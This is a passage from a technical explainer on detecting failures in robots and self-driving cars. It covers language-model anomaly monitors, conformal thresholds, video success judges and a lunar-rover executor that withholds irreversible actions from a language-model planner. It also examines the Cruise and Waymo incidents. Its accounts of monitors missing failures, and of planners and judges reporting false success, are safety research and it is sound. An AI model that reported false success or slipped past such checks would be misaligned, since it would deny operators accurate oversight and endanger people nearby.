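Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to make this judgement. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings, such as a stop sign on a billboard. A program put the list into a prompt with a description of the driving task and an instruction to reason about whether anything in the scene could cause the car to make a mistake. The model then classified the scene as normal or anomalous. Nobody trained the model on driving data. It had no numerical threshold to adjust, so an engineer who wanted fewer alarms would have had to reword the prompt.

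The monitor was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 69 handmade episodes. In 49 of them, the car passed a billboard with a stop sign, a truck carrying a traffic light, or a strange object in the next lane, such as an elephant or a boat. The monitor was compared with the Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, which estimates how uncertain an object detector's predictions are, given its training data. A second test measured how well the monitors recognised mistakes by the car's object detector.

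| Monitor | Anomalies detected | False alarms | Detector mistakes recognised | False alarms in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The 92% detection rate needs careful interpretation because Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while it was in view, but counted false alarms separately for each observation. Random alarms on 22% of observations would also detect 92% of the anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, because 1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92. The Mahalanobis distance is a better comparison. It had nearly the same false alarm rate under the same counting but detected only 48% of anomalies, so the language model did improve detection. When given a correct list of objects instead of the object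 detector's output, the language model detected every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

In the second test, the language model raised alarms more often when the car's object detector was right than when it was wrong. The model received a list of objects from a separate detector, not the car's own, so it could not directly detect these errors. SCOD did far better on this test but far worse on the anomalies, so a designer has reason to run both.

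Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for floods and work zones. In every anomalous episode, the danger was that the car would stop where it shouldn't, such as in the middle of an intersection. The test didn't include the opposite mistake of driving on into danger. The researchers also had to give the object detector a vocabulary of objects and places to look for. If nobody includes "standing water", the detector won't report it to the language model, so even this monitor depends partly on a list.

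Another problem is that a language model that reasons in sentences is slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast stage to look for anything unusual, then a slow language model to decide whether it matters.

The fast stage uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or image so that similar content gets similar numbers. The system stores the embeddings e₁, e₂, … of scenes from normal operation. In its simplest form, the score of a new scene with embedding e is

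s = −max (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|), taken over all stored scenes i

The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a high score means that even the closest stored scene is a poor match. To set the threshold, the program scores each stored scene against all the others and takes the value that 95% of these scores don't exceed. It excludes the scene itself because that would always be a perfect match.

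On the CARLA scenes from the 2023 study, this simple comparison, with scores averaged over the five closest matches, did better than prompting a large model for an assessment. The table gives the main results.

| Method | Input | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | List of objects | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | Image | 89% | 10% |
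| MPNet embedding | List of objects | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embedding | List of objects | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embedding | Image | 86% | 5% |

The MPNet and Mistral figures are based on a correct list of objects. A real object detector would probably make them worse, as one did for the language model in 2023. All the models in the table are at least two years old, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging what a monitor could achieve with a current model.

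The delays differ even more than the detection rates. Sinha and colleagues measured them on a computer small enough for a drone to carry, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 running remotely. The last column shows how far a car moving at 15 m/s travels during each delay.

| Step | Average delay (s) | Distance travelled (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector and MPNet | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Object detector and Mistral | 0.35 | 5 |
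| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 3.1 | 47 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 | 283 |

A car can run the fast stage all the time, but it has to slow down before the slow model finishes. In return, the slow model prevents many needless interventions. On written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the unusual situations that were dangerous and in 10% of those that weren't. If these rates held on the road and the two stages made independent errors, adding the slow model to a fast stage with 95% detection and 5% false alarms would reduce detection to about 85% and false alarms to about 0.5%.

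The 5% false alarm rates also depend on where the stored scenes come from. The reference images for CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text, included the test routes without the strange objects. When Sinha and colleagues kept only images from other routes, CLIP's false alarms rose from 5% to 57%, because it flagged unfamiliar street corners where nothing was wrong. Any threshold set from past runs can cause similar false alarms in new places.

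### A threshold from past successes

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that guarantees a false alarm rate, provided that one assumption holds. It works with any detector that gives each run a score, and it has four steps:

1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the detector, and record the highest score in each.
2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
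3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm if a new run exceeds it.

With 99 successful runs and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

If nothing distinguishes a new successful run from the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which happens in 5 cases out of 100. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or on how good the detector is.

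The assumption behind "nothing distinguishes the new run" is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the runs wouldn't change the probability of seeing those scores. Even when it holds, the guarantee is narrower than it sounds:

- It covers false alarms only. A program that gave every run a random score would meet the 5% target, and would detect 5% of failures.
- The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the designer might have collected. With one particular set, the long-run false alarm rate will usually be somewhere between 1.7% and 10%.
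- Strict targets need a lot of data. A 5% target requires at least 19 successful runs, and a target of one in 1,000 requires 999.

The assumption no longer holds in a new city or season. Suppose a van's scores on successful summer runs are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, which puts the threshold at about 13.3. The van drives equally well in all three rows below, but the detector responds to low sun and unfamiliar road markings.

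| Conditions | Average score of successful runs | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same city, summer | 10 | 5% |
| Same city, low winter sun | 12 | 26% |
| New city | 14 | 64% |

Scores can also shift downward. If they are 4 points lower on quiet country roads, false alarms almost vanish, but a failure that would have scored 15 in the city scores 11 and goes undetected. An operator who looked only at false alarms would mistake this for an improvement.

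Many runs from one place don't solve the problem either. A car usually drives through one kind of weather on each trip, as Sinha and colleagues noted in 2022, whereas engineers train its models on a shuffled mixture of trips. If all 99 calibration runs were on one rainy afternoon, the guarantee covers a hundredth run that afternoon but not the first run on a dry day. The designer can calibrate separately for each setting, but at 99 runs each, covering five cities in four seasons would take 1,980 successful runs, and a newly added city has none.

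### Watching the policy

Some monitors observe the policy, the network that controls the robot, instead of the robot's surroundings. They check the policy's inputs, actions or internal calculations for signs that a run is going wrong. Nearly all the evidence on these monitors comes from robot arms.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs only. They compared several scores, and the best overall uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into ordinary random noise. An unfamiliar observation comes out far from the centre of that noise, and the score is its squared distance from the centre. The threshold for raising an alarm changes during the run, because a score that is normal while the arm closes its gripper may be alarming while it waits. Xu and colleagues set the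 threshold by conformal calibration, so that a successful run should stay below it from start to finish with a chosen probability.

FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Guessing gives 50%. Both figures average the results of whichever score did best in each setting, so the optimizer's curse applies, and a designer who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy. The leading score took at most 0.04 seconds per step. An earlier method, which samples 256 possible action sequences at each step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones, took 1.45 seconds.

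These experiments also tested the effect of changed conditions. In simulation, the researchers raised the camera by 10 cm mid-run, and a threshold calibrated on normal runs still worked well. On the real robot, they started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, and the same kind of threshold sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the successful runs in these conditions were often slow and jerky, so some may have deserved an alarm. Calibrating on successful runs from the new setting can help, but someone has to collect those runs first.

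*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. A small network converts features from the model's last layer into a failure score. Unlike FAIL-Detect, it trains on both successful and failed runs. The researchers tested it on tasks that were not in its training data.

The researchers measured how often each detector gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Averaged over four simulated tests with unseen tasks, SAFE reached 78.0 and the best alternative 73.9. FAIL-Detect's best scoring method, adapted to use failed runs as well, reached 71.0. On familiar tasks SAFE led by only one point, 82.3 to 81.3. It added less than a millisecond of computation per step, which would be fast enough for a car. However, the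 promised false alarm rate depends on exchangeability, which doesn't hold here because the researchers calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks and applied it to unfamiliar ones. A designer therefore can't rely on that rate for a new task.

Detectors that read internal features lose accuracy when a scene is cluttered, the lighting changes or someone rewords the instruction, according to the review of the field in *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026). The review also cites SAFECAST, a successor to SAFE that recovers part of the lost accuracy by training on deliberately altered scenes.

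Another successor, *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026), needs no failed runs. It measures how far the model's features are from those in its training data, and how inconsistent each new set of planned movements is with the last. According to the paper, this can miss failures in which both stay consistent, such as "confidently stopping or ignoring a language instruction".

The scoring methods and low computing requirements are the parts of this work most likely to carry over to vehicles. Learned driving models also have internal features and revise their planned movements many times a second, so a monitor could look for hesitation at a confusing junction, much as it does when a robot arm misses its grip.

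The accuracy figures are less likely to carry over to cars. An arm repeats a short task from a similar starting position, so the alarm threshold can vary with the time elapsed. Car trips vary in length and traffic, so a designer would have to base the threshold on something else, such as the manoeuvre in progress. The arms in these experiments also typically failed by dropping things, freezing or moving erratically, whereas a car can fail by driving in a closed but empty lane, where it may move more smoothly than usual. Most arms can stop as soon as an alarm sounds, but a car cannot always do so.

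### Judging the result from video

A model can also assess from a recording of an attempt whether the robot followed the instruction. It could run after each task and override a "goal reached" flag. Researchers already use such models to score robots and select training data, often treating the models' answers as correct.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 of these judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. Each judge received the instruction and the video or still images, then decided whether the attempt had succeeded. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, whereas many earlier tests used staged or edited ones. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, although the test did not include the largest current models.

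When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to answer "success", which is the more harmful mistake in a check for false success. All 30 attempts in one of the sources were failures, so the results there show how many failures each judge accepted.

| Judge | Mean balanced accuracy | Failures accepted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 18 of 30 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 8 of 30 |
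| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 14 of 30 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.62 | 30 of 30 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.51 | 0 of 30 |

The judge with the best overall accuracy accepted 60% of these failures. With only 30 attempts, the true rate could be from about 42% to 75%. In another experiment with different settings, the same model accepted 13 of the 30. RoboFAC-7B has a perfect score in the last column because it labels almost everything a failure, so it would reject most correct arrivals too.

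Even an unreliable judge can be useful. Suppose a robot succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts but always reports success. A judge that accepts 95% of successes and 40% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 0.775. It accepts 855 successes and 40 failures, so about 4.5% of accepted runs are failures, compared with 10% of all runs. Somebody must then review the 105 rejected runs, 45 of which were successes.

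The judges did best when the outcome depended on which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop a millimetre short of its slot, none scored above 0.60. Longer reasoning didn't help, and the judges tended to reason longer when they were wrong. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that settles the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

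Video judges may do better on vehicles than on assembly, because checking whether a van has stopped at the right house is more like seeing which object moved than seeing whether a peg is fully in. But nobody has established this with these judges, since all 14 sources show robot arms at a table. The judge would also need information about what the right house looks like.

Specialised training can make a judge look better than it is. All five purpose-built judges in the test did worse than the general models their developers started from. A newer judge shows a similar pattern. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained an open model on 52,598 recorded attempts to estimate the probability of success from ten frames and the instruction. Users can therefore set a stricter threshold than 50%. On 268 new recordings of the same type of robot, the model's balanced accuracy was 95.2%.

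On the scale used for SAFE, Chen's judge scored 99.3 on those recordings but 89.0 on 459 recordings from other laboratories and robots. The model Chen started from scored 90.0 on the same 459 without the extra training. These are Chen's own figures, but the individual predictions are published, so others can check them. An operator who calibrated such a judge on its own vehicles and then bought a different model of vehicle would need to test the judge again.

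### Shared blind spots

A learned checker may fail in the same situations as the learned planner it checks. A detector like SAFE reads only the policy's features, so it can't distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one when those features are the same in both. A checker with its own camera avoids that limit, but it may still have learned from data similar to the planner's.

Navasardyan and colleagues measured how often their judges made the same mistakes. For each pair, they divided the number of attempts both judged wrongly by the number at least one judged wrongly. The average over all pairs was 0.28, so they conclude that the judges mostly fail on different attempts.

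That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B were wrong on roughly 26% and 24% of attempts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.26 × 0.24 = 6.2% of attempts, and the overlap would be

0.062 / (0.26 + 0.24 − 0.062) ≈ 0.14

The measured overlap between Gemini's and Gemma's errors was 0.27, which implies that both were wrong on about 10.6% of attempts. Gemma was wrong about 41% of the time when Gemini was wrong, compared with 24% overall. The three strongest judges were all wrong on 134 attempts, compared with about 43 expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among them scored 0.78, only slightly above the best judge's 0.76, and used about three times as much computation.

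Part of this overlap may come from the recordings. If the camera never shows whether a part is in its slot, the judges lack the evidence to decide, and all of them lean towards "success". A better camera angle might then help more than another model. Combining different kinds of detector seems more promising than adding similar ones, because SCOD and the language model had opposite strengths in CARLA.

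These figures compare judges with one another. A designer needs to know how often the judge is wrong when the planner is also wrong, and no study appears to have measured this for a vehicle. The judge's error rate across all failures is probably lower, because it includes failures that a judge might easily detect but the planner would have reported anyway, such as a robot getting stuck halfway. The judge is needed when the planner declares success in the wrong place, and a place that resembles the goal closely enough to mislead the planner may well mislead the judge.

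## Acting when a check fails or cannot decide

A check at the end of a delivery can show that the van is at the right house or the wrong one. It can also be inconclusive, for example because a hedge hides the house number or the camera lens is dirty. Nav2's behaviour tree has no status for an inconclusive check, so an engineer using it has to treat the result as a success or a failure.

### Verified, refuted or undecided

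A three-valued verdict avoids treating missing evidence as success or failure. A condition is verified when evidence shows that it holds, refuted when evidence shows that it doesn't, and undecided when the evidence shows neither.

Suppose the van makes 1,000 deliveries and goes to the wrong house on 20 of them. After it parks, a camera program compares the house number with the order. The program can read the number at 70% of houses and never misreads one.

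| Verdict | Right house | Wrong house |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 686 | 0 |
| Refuted | 0 | 14 |
| Undecided | 294 | 6 |

If a yes-or-no flag counts every delivery without a detected mismatch as successful, the van records 986 successes, 6 of them false. Requiring a match eliminates the false successes, but the van then reports 294 correct deliveries as failures. Among the 300 undecided deliveries, 2% are wrong, the same share as before the check, so the check adds no information about them. With a third verdict, "undecided", the operator can limit extra effort to those 300, for instance by moving the van for a better view or asking the customer.

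Missing evidence can also be a warning. Suppose the creek floods on one day in 100, and the water gauge fails on 1% of dry days but on 30% of flooded ones, because floods damage it. When the gauge sends no reading, the chance of a flood is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.0099), or about 23%. A program that treats a missing reading as "no water detected" would send the van into a flooded creek on almost a quarter of the days when the gauge fails.

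### Which actions may run on an assumption

A vehicle that stopped whenever a check could not decide would rarely finish a trip. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases that depends on whether the robot can undo the action. The paper's simulated rover repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A language model proposes the actions, and a separate program, the executor, decides which may run.

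The executor keeps a list of facts, each marked true, false or undecided, and only measurements can change an entry. After each action, sensors test whether the expected effects occurred. If a test is inconclusive, the executor marks the fact undecided, even if it was known before. EvoPlan, by contrast, copies an action's expected effects straight into its record. The lunar base's inventory may be wrong, so the executor passes it to the planner only as guesses.

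| Type of action | The executor allows it if |
|---|---|
| Reversible | No precondition is known to be false |
| Irreversible | Every precondition is known to be true |

Reaching for a spare part in the slot named in the inventory is reversible, since finding the slot empty wastes only a few seconds. The two actions that count as irreversible are removing a module from a powered unit, which ruins the connector, and handing over cargo, which then locks in place.

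When an irreversible action has undecided preconditions, the executor looks for the least demanding set of measurements that would settle them in time. Removing a module from a powered unit also requires permission from Earth, which arrives 308.5 seconds after the rover requests it. In most of the missions, Earth sets below the horizon 925 seconds after the start, so the rover must send its request within the first 616.5 seconds. If no measurements can settle the preconditions in time, the rover holds and reports which action is blocked.

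The first theorem states that no irreversible action ever runs on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. It assumes that:

- the facts the rover trusts at the start are true
- an action changes only the facts listed as its effects
- any fact that can change by itself is measured just before each action, and doesn't change between the measurement and the action
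- every measurement is true, and every "verified" or "refuted" verdict is correct

The list starts out accurate, each update enters either the correct value or "undecided", and no fact changes unnoticed before an action. So if the list shows every precondition as true, they are all true. This proof doesn't depend on the planner, because the planner can't write to the list.

With the theorem, users have to trust the sensors and whoever wrote the preconditions, rather than the planner. If nobody had listed "the stand is empty" as a precondition for handing over cargo, the rover could put a crate on top of another one without violating the theorem.

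### Results with right and wrong measurements

In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, the rover never took a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible action with a false precondition. Under a comparison rule, which allows any action unless a precondition is known to be false, it did so in 7% of the trials. The absence of hazardous actions mostly confirms that the software follows the rule being tested, because these trials satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design.

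Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 hazardous trials under the comparison rule, including some with measurement errors. In 1,405, the rover had never measured the false precondition, and in another 616 the measurement had been inconclusive. Nearly all these failures therefore came from treating "undecided" as good enough, just as the van's flag counts an unreadable house number as a success.

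Other runs used a language model as the planner and simulated the rover's physics in detail. In 58 runs under the proposed rule, the executor received 23 proposals for irreversible actions with undecided preconditions and withheld them all. The comparison rule let all 21 such proposals through, and eight were hazardous. In six of those, the rover released cargo onto an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up again.

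The extra checks were usually quick. In 17 of 19 cases, the rover only had to read one serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds. But the rover can only read a plate when its gripper is empty, and on one delivery it had already picked up the cargo. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking the cargo up again took about eight minutes, so it is better to schedule a check before the robot does something it would have to undo.

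Verifying every precondition of every action was just as safe but slower. The median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.10 times under the proposed rule. Verifying everything could also leave the rover stuck. The rover had to put down what it was holding to read a plate, but it wasn't allowed to put anything down until it knew which surfaces were free, and it had to read plates to learn that.

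Huang and colleagues then made some of the measurements wrong.

| Share of measurements that were wrong | Trials | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 5,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4 |

The rule tolerates some error because a wrong measurement is dangerous only when it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true. In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of measurements were wrong, well within the range of error rates at which no hazardous actions occurred. But the trials drew each error independently, whereas low sun or a dirty lens could spoil many measurements at once. The rover also relies on its pose estimate to check whether it has reached a place, with a tolerance of 0.25 m. If it mistook one place for another, it could therefore wrongly list its arrival as "verified", just as the warehouse robot reports success in the wrong aisle.

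In one of the 58 runs, the rover finished the task but couldn't obtain the evidence, so it didn't report success. The published totals imply that all 48 runs that reported success had succeeded. Leaving one success in 49 unreported is a reasonable trade for having no false reports of success, provided that somebody can look into the unreported run. The record should also show that the task may be finished, because repeating a completed delivery can cause new problems.

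### The last point at which a check helps

Driving into a flooded creek is irreversible if the van stalls or the water carries it away. The formal definition used for the rover would probably still class it as reversible, because the definition covers only what an action does when its preconditions hold, and a van that has driven over a dry crossing can drive back. In the rover's model, a reversible action with a false precondition is also assumed to stop without changing anything. That is reasonable for a gripper reaching into an empty slot, but wrong for a van entering deep water. For driving, a designer should classify each action by what happens when its precondition is false.

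The van then needs a "verified dry" verdict before it enters the crossing, and how late that verdict can arrive depends on what the van will do if it doesn't get one. If it will take the bridge instead, it needs the verdict by junction W, 1 minute from the depot. If a dispatcher needs 90 seconds to answer a question about the creek, the van has to ask 30 seconds before it leaves the depot, or wait at the junction.

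After W, the van can still stop before the water. At speed v, with t seconds to process the image and a braking deceleration of a, the verdict has to come at a distance of at least

v × t + v² / (2a)

At 15 m/s on a wet road, the van needs 52.5 m to stop, including 15 m travelled during 1 second of processing and 37.5 m of braking at 3 m/s². If the camera can judge the surface only 30 m ahead, the van has to slow to about 10.7 m/s, or 39 km/h, before it gets that close. Slowing down helps if it lets the camera judge the surface while the van still has room to stop, and the van then stops unless the road is verified dry. Waymo's car in San Antonio slowed down but drove into the flood anyway.

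| Response | What has to be true for it to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A verdict arrives before the stopping point | Risk of a rear-end collision |
| Reroute | The other road is open, and the junction is still ahead | A longer trip |
| Stop in lane | Traffic behind can stop in time | A blocked lane |
| Pull over | The way to the roadside is clear, and nobody is under the car | Further movement in an unclear situation |
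| Ask a person | The connection works, and the person can see enough | Waiting, and a possible wrong answer |

Stopping in the lane requires the least information about the car's surroundings. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic but depends on the map, the car's position and the detection of nearby people, any of which may have caused the alarm. Engineers call the resulting safe state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop, which need not be the lowest-risk option available.

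### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise (2024) published an engineering review of the crash by the consulting firm Exponent, with parts of it blacked out. It gives this sequence:

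| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software classifies it as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
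| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software chose a fallback based on where it located the impact. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but for a side impact the car pulled over. The software located the impact from the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. Just before the collision, the laser scanners that supplied this position detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The published description mentions front, rear, left and right impacts but not an "undecided" category, which would have suited this evidence.

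The pull-over had its own goal check, which required the car to be in an acceptable stopping place in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane when it first stopped, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the check failed and the car moved off. Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If the car had completed the manoeuvre, it would presumably have recorded a successful pull-over even though the pedestrian was still underneath.

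The car stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent rates, although the software never recognised that someone was trapped. The disagreement between wheel sensors worked much like a residual test, but took about four seconds of movement to trigger the stop. Without this check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track them.

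Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise's fallbacks for malfunctions ranged from finishing the trip to pulling over to stopping quickly in the lane when the main driving system was lost. Such fallbacks work when the software can identify which part has failed, but here the parts worked and the software misidentified what had happened. The Simplex arrangement has the same gap if engineers verify the simple controller only for situations that the software identifies correctly.

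Under the lunar rover's rule, the car could not move after hitting a person until "nobody is under the car" had been verified. Koopman similarly argues that the car should have needed at least permission from remote staff, who connected only when it was already pulling over. The recall that followed covered 950 vehicles, and NHTSA quotes Cruise's description of the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary".

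In a later collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, hit a student and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the NTSB. It stayed there until a remote worker, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb. This case was easier than the Cruise collision because the student got up and walked to the side of the road, but it shows that a car can wait for a person's instruction before it clears the lane.

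### When many cars stop at once

Stopping has drawbacks even when nobody is hurt. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car blocked traffic at Oak and Cole Streets, which had flooded, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, which compiles press reports. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through the water. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm. It paused the whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. and had not resumed it by 3 p.m.

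These accounts don't establish whether the cars' software stopped them or they broke down in the water. If the software stopped them, that was probably still better than driving deeper, but the jams show that a stopped car needs help quickly.

Suppose a storm makes 100 cars stop and ask for help at the same moment. If 10 remote workers need 2 minutes per car, the last car waits 20 minutes. On a street where 10 vehicles arrive per minute, a queue of 200 builds up behind it. Once the street is clear, 30 vehicles can leave per minute while 10 more arrive, so the queue takes another 10 minutes to disappear. The total delay is

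½ × 200 × (20 + 10) = 3,000 vehicle-minutes

If the last car waited only 10 minutes, the total would be 750. Halving the wait cuts the total delay to a quarter, so an operator gains a lot from staffing for the worst storm or having fewer cars on the road when it arrives. For a fleet, pausing the service early is like choosing the bridge before junction W. Passengers lose their rides, but cars still at the depot can't block a street.

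### When the person is wrong

The rover's theorem assumes that an answer from Earth is reliable because the rover asks only for permission, and the ground team decides whether to grant it. A remote worker who describes a street scene is reporting an observation, which can be wrong.

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker gave a wrong answer. The bus had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The NTSB found that the car had sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and that a worker in Novi, Michigan, had replied "No". Another vehicle passed the bus between the question and the answer. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports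 that passing vehicles had prompted the question, which would mean that other drivers' violations helped cast doubt on a correct stop.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't explain why the worker answered "No". The wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions. A worker might answer "No" because the vehicle doesn't look like a school bus, its signals seem to be off, or the signals aren't visible in the video. Separate questions about the bus and the stop arms, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would distinguish these cases. The Star also mentions a 14 January incident involving a Waymo car and a school bus on a special-needs route, but doesn't report whether remote staff were involved.

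Even a reliable worker's answer shouldn't always settle the matter. Suppose the car's own sensors give a 95% chance that the bus is loading, or odds of 19 to 1, and that remote workers are wrong 2% of the time in either direction. After a "No", the odds are

19 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.39

which is still a 28% chance that children are boarding. This assumes that the worker's errors are independent of the car's. A car that discards its own evidence as soon as a person answers would drive off anyway.

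An operator can keep the car stopped as soon as a remote worker answers "Yes", but a "No" could release it only if the car's cameras also show that the stop arms have folded in, or if a second worker agrees. Some cars would then wait longer behind parked buses whose lights are off. The rule must still let a person overrule the car in some cases, because operators also need remote staff to free cars that have stopped for no good reason.

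## Measuring whether the detector works

Many of the calculations so far have assumed error rates, such as a remote worker being wrong 2% of the time. An operator has to measure those rates. The planner's logs can't reliably show which trips succeeded, because a false success can leave a log that looks exactly like that of a correct trip.

### Four kinds of trip

Every trip has an internal success signal and a true outcome, and either can be good or bad. Here is an invented week for a fleet of about the size that Waymo reported to the Los Angeles Times in May 2026, with just over half a million trips:

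| | Outcome right | Outcome wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reports success | 499,950 | 50 |
| Planner reports failure | 100 | 1,900 |

The most important cell holds the 50 false successes, where the signal is positive but the outcome is wrong. The planner also failed on the 1,900 trips in the cell below, but it reported those failures, so somebody could send help.

Operators naturally investigate the failures that the planner reports, but reviewing all 2,000 of them fills in only the bottom row of the table. Every wrong outcome they confirm is one that the planner reported, so the planner appears to catch 1,900 out of 1,900, or 100%. It actually catches 1,900 out of 1,950, or 97%. If there had been 5,000 false successes instead of 50, it would have caught only 28%, and the review would still have produced a figure of 100%.

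To fill in the missing cell, the operator must also review reported successes. It should choose them at random and hide the planner's verdict from the reviewers, who may otherwise tend to agree with it. The reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the planner, such as camera images they can compare with the customer's original request.

Random samples have to be large when false successes are rare. If 50 of 500,000 trips are false successes, a random sample of 1,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires reviewing about 30,000 trips, which takes 1,500 hours at three minutes per trip.

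Sampling risky trips more heavily reduces the number of trips to review. Suppose 10,000 of the week's trips pass close to a listed road closure or a flood warning, and these include 40 of the 50 false successes. Reviewing a random 2,000 of these trips finds 8 false successes on average. Since the reviewers checked one in five of the risky trips, they multiply 8 by five, which gives the correct total of 40.

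The reviewers still need to sample the other 490,000 trips, because those include the failures that nobody foresaw. If they check 1,000 of these trips and find nothing wrong, the group could still contain as many as 1,470 false successes.

### The rule of three

That upper limit comes from a short calculation known as the rule of three. If a share p of trips are false successes, the probability of finding none in n randomly chosen trips is

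(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the true rate of false successes is above about 3/n, a review of n trips has less than a 5% chance of finding none. A review that finds none therefore bounds the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 trips the bound is 0.3%. For 500,000 it is 6 per million, so a fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week could still average three false successes a week.

The rule assumes the reviewers would have noticed every failure. If they notice only a share s, the bound becomes 3/(sn). At s = 0.5 it doubles to 12 per million, and at s = 0.01 it is 600 per million. In the invented week the true rate is 100 per million, yet reviewers who noticed 1% of false successes would find none in 500,000 trips about 61% of the time. An automatic review that compares the estimated position with the goal has s = 0 for a robot in the wrong aisle, so no number of clean trips would put an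 upper bound on the rate of that failure.

An operator can measure s by slipping trips known to be wrong, taken from past incidents or fault-injection runs, into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers catch all 60 planted trips, the rule of three puts their miss rate at 5% or less for failures of the kinds planted.

A review that finds no failures covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. Half a million trips in a dry week give no useful upper bound on the failure rate in floods. A software update can also change the failure rate, as Waymo's August 2025 update did around school buses.

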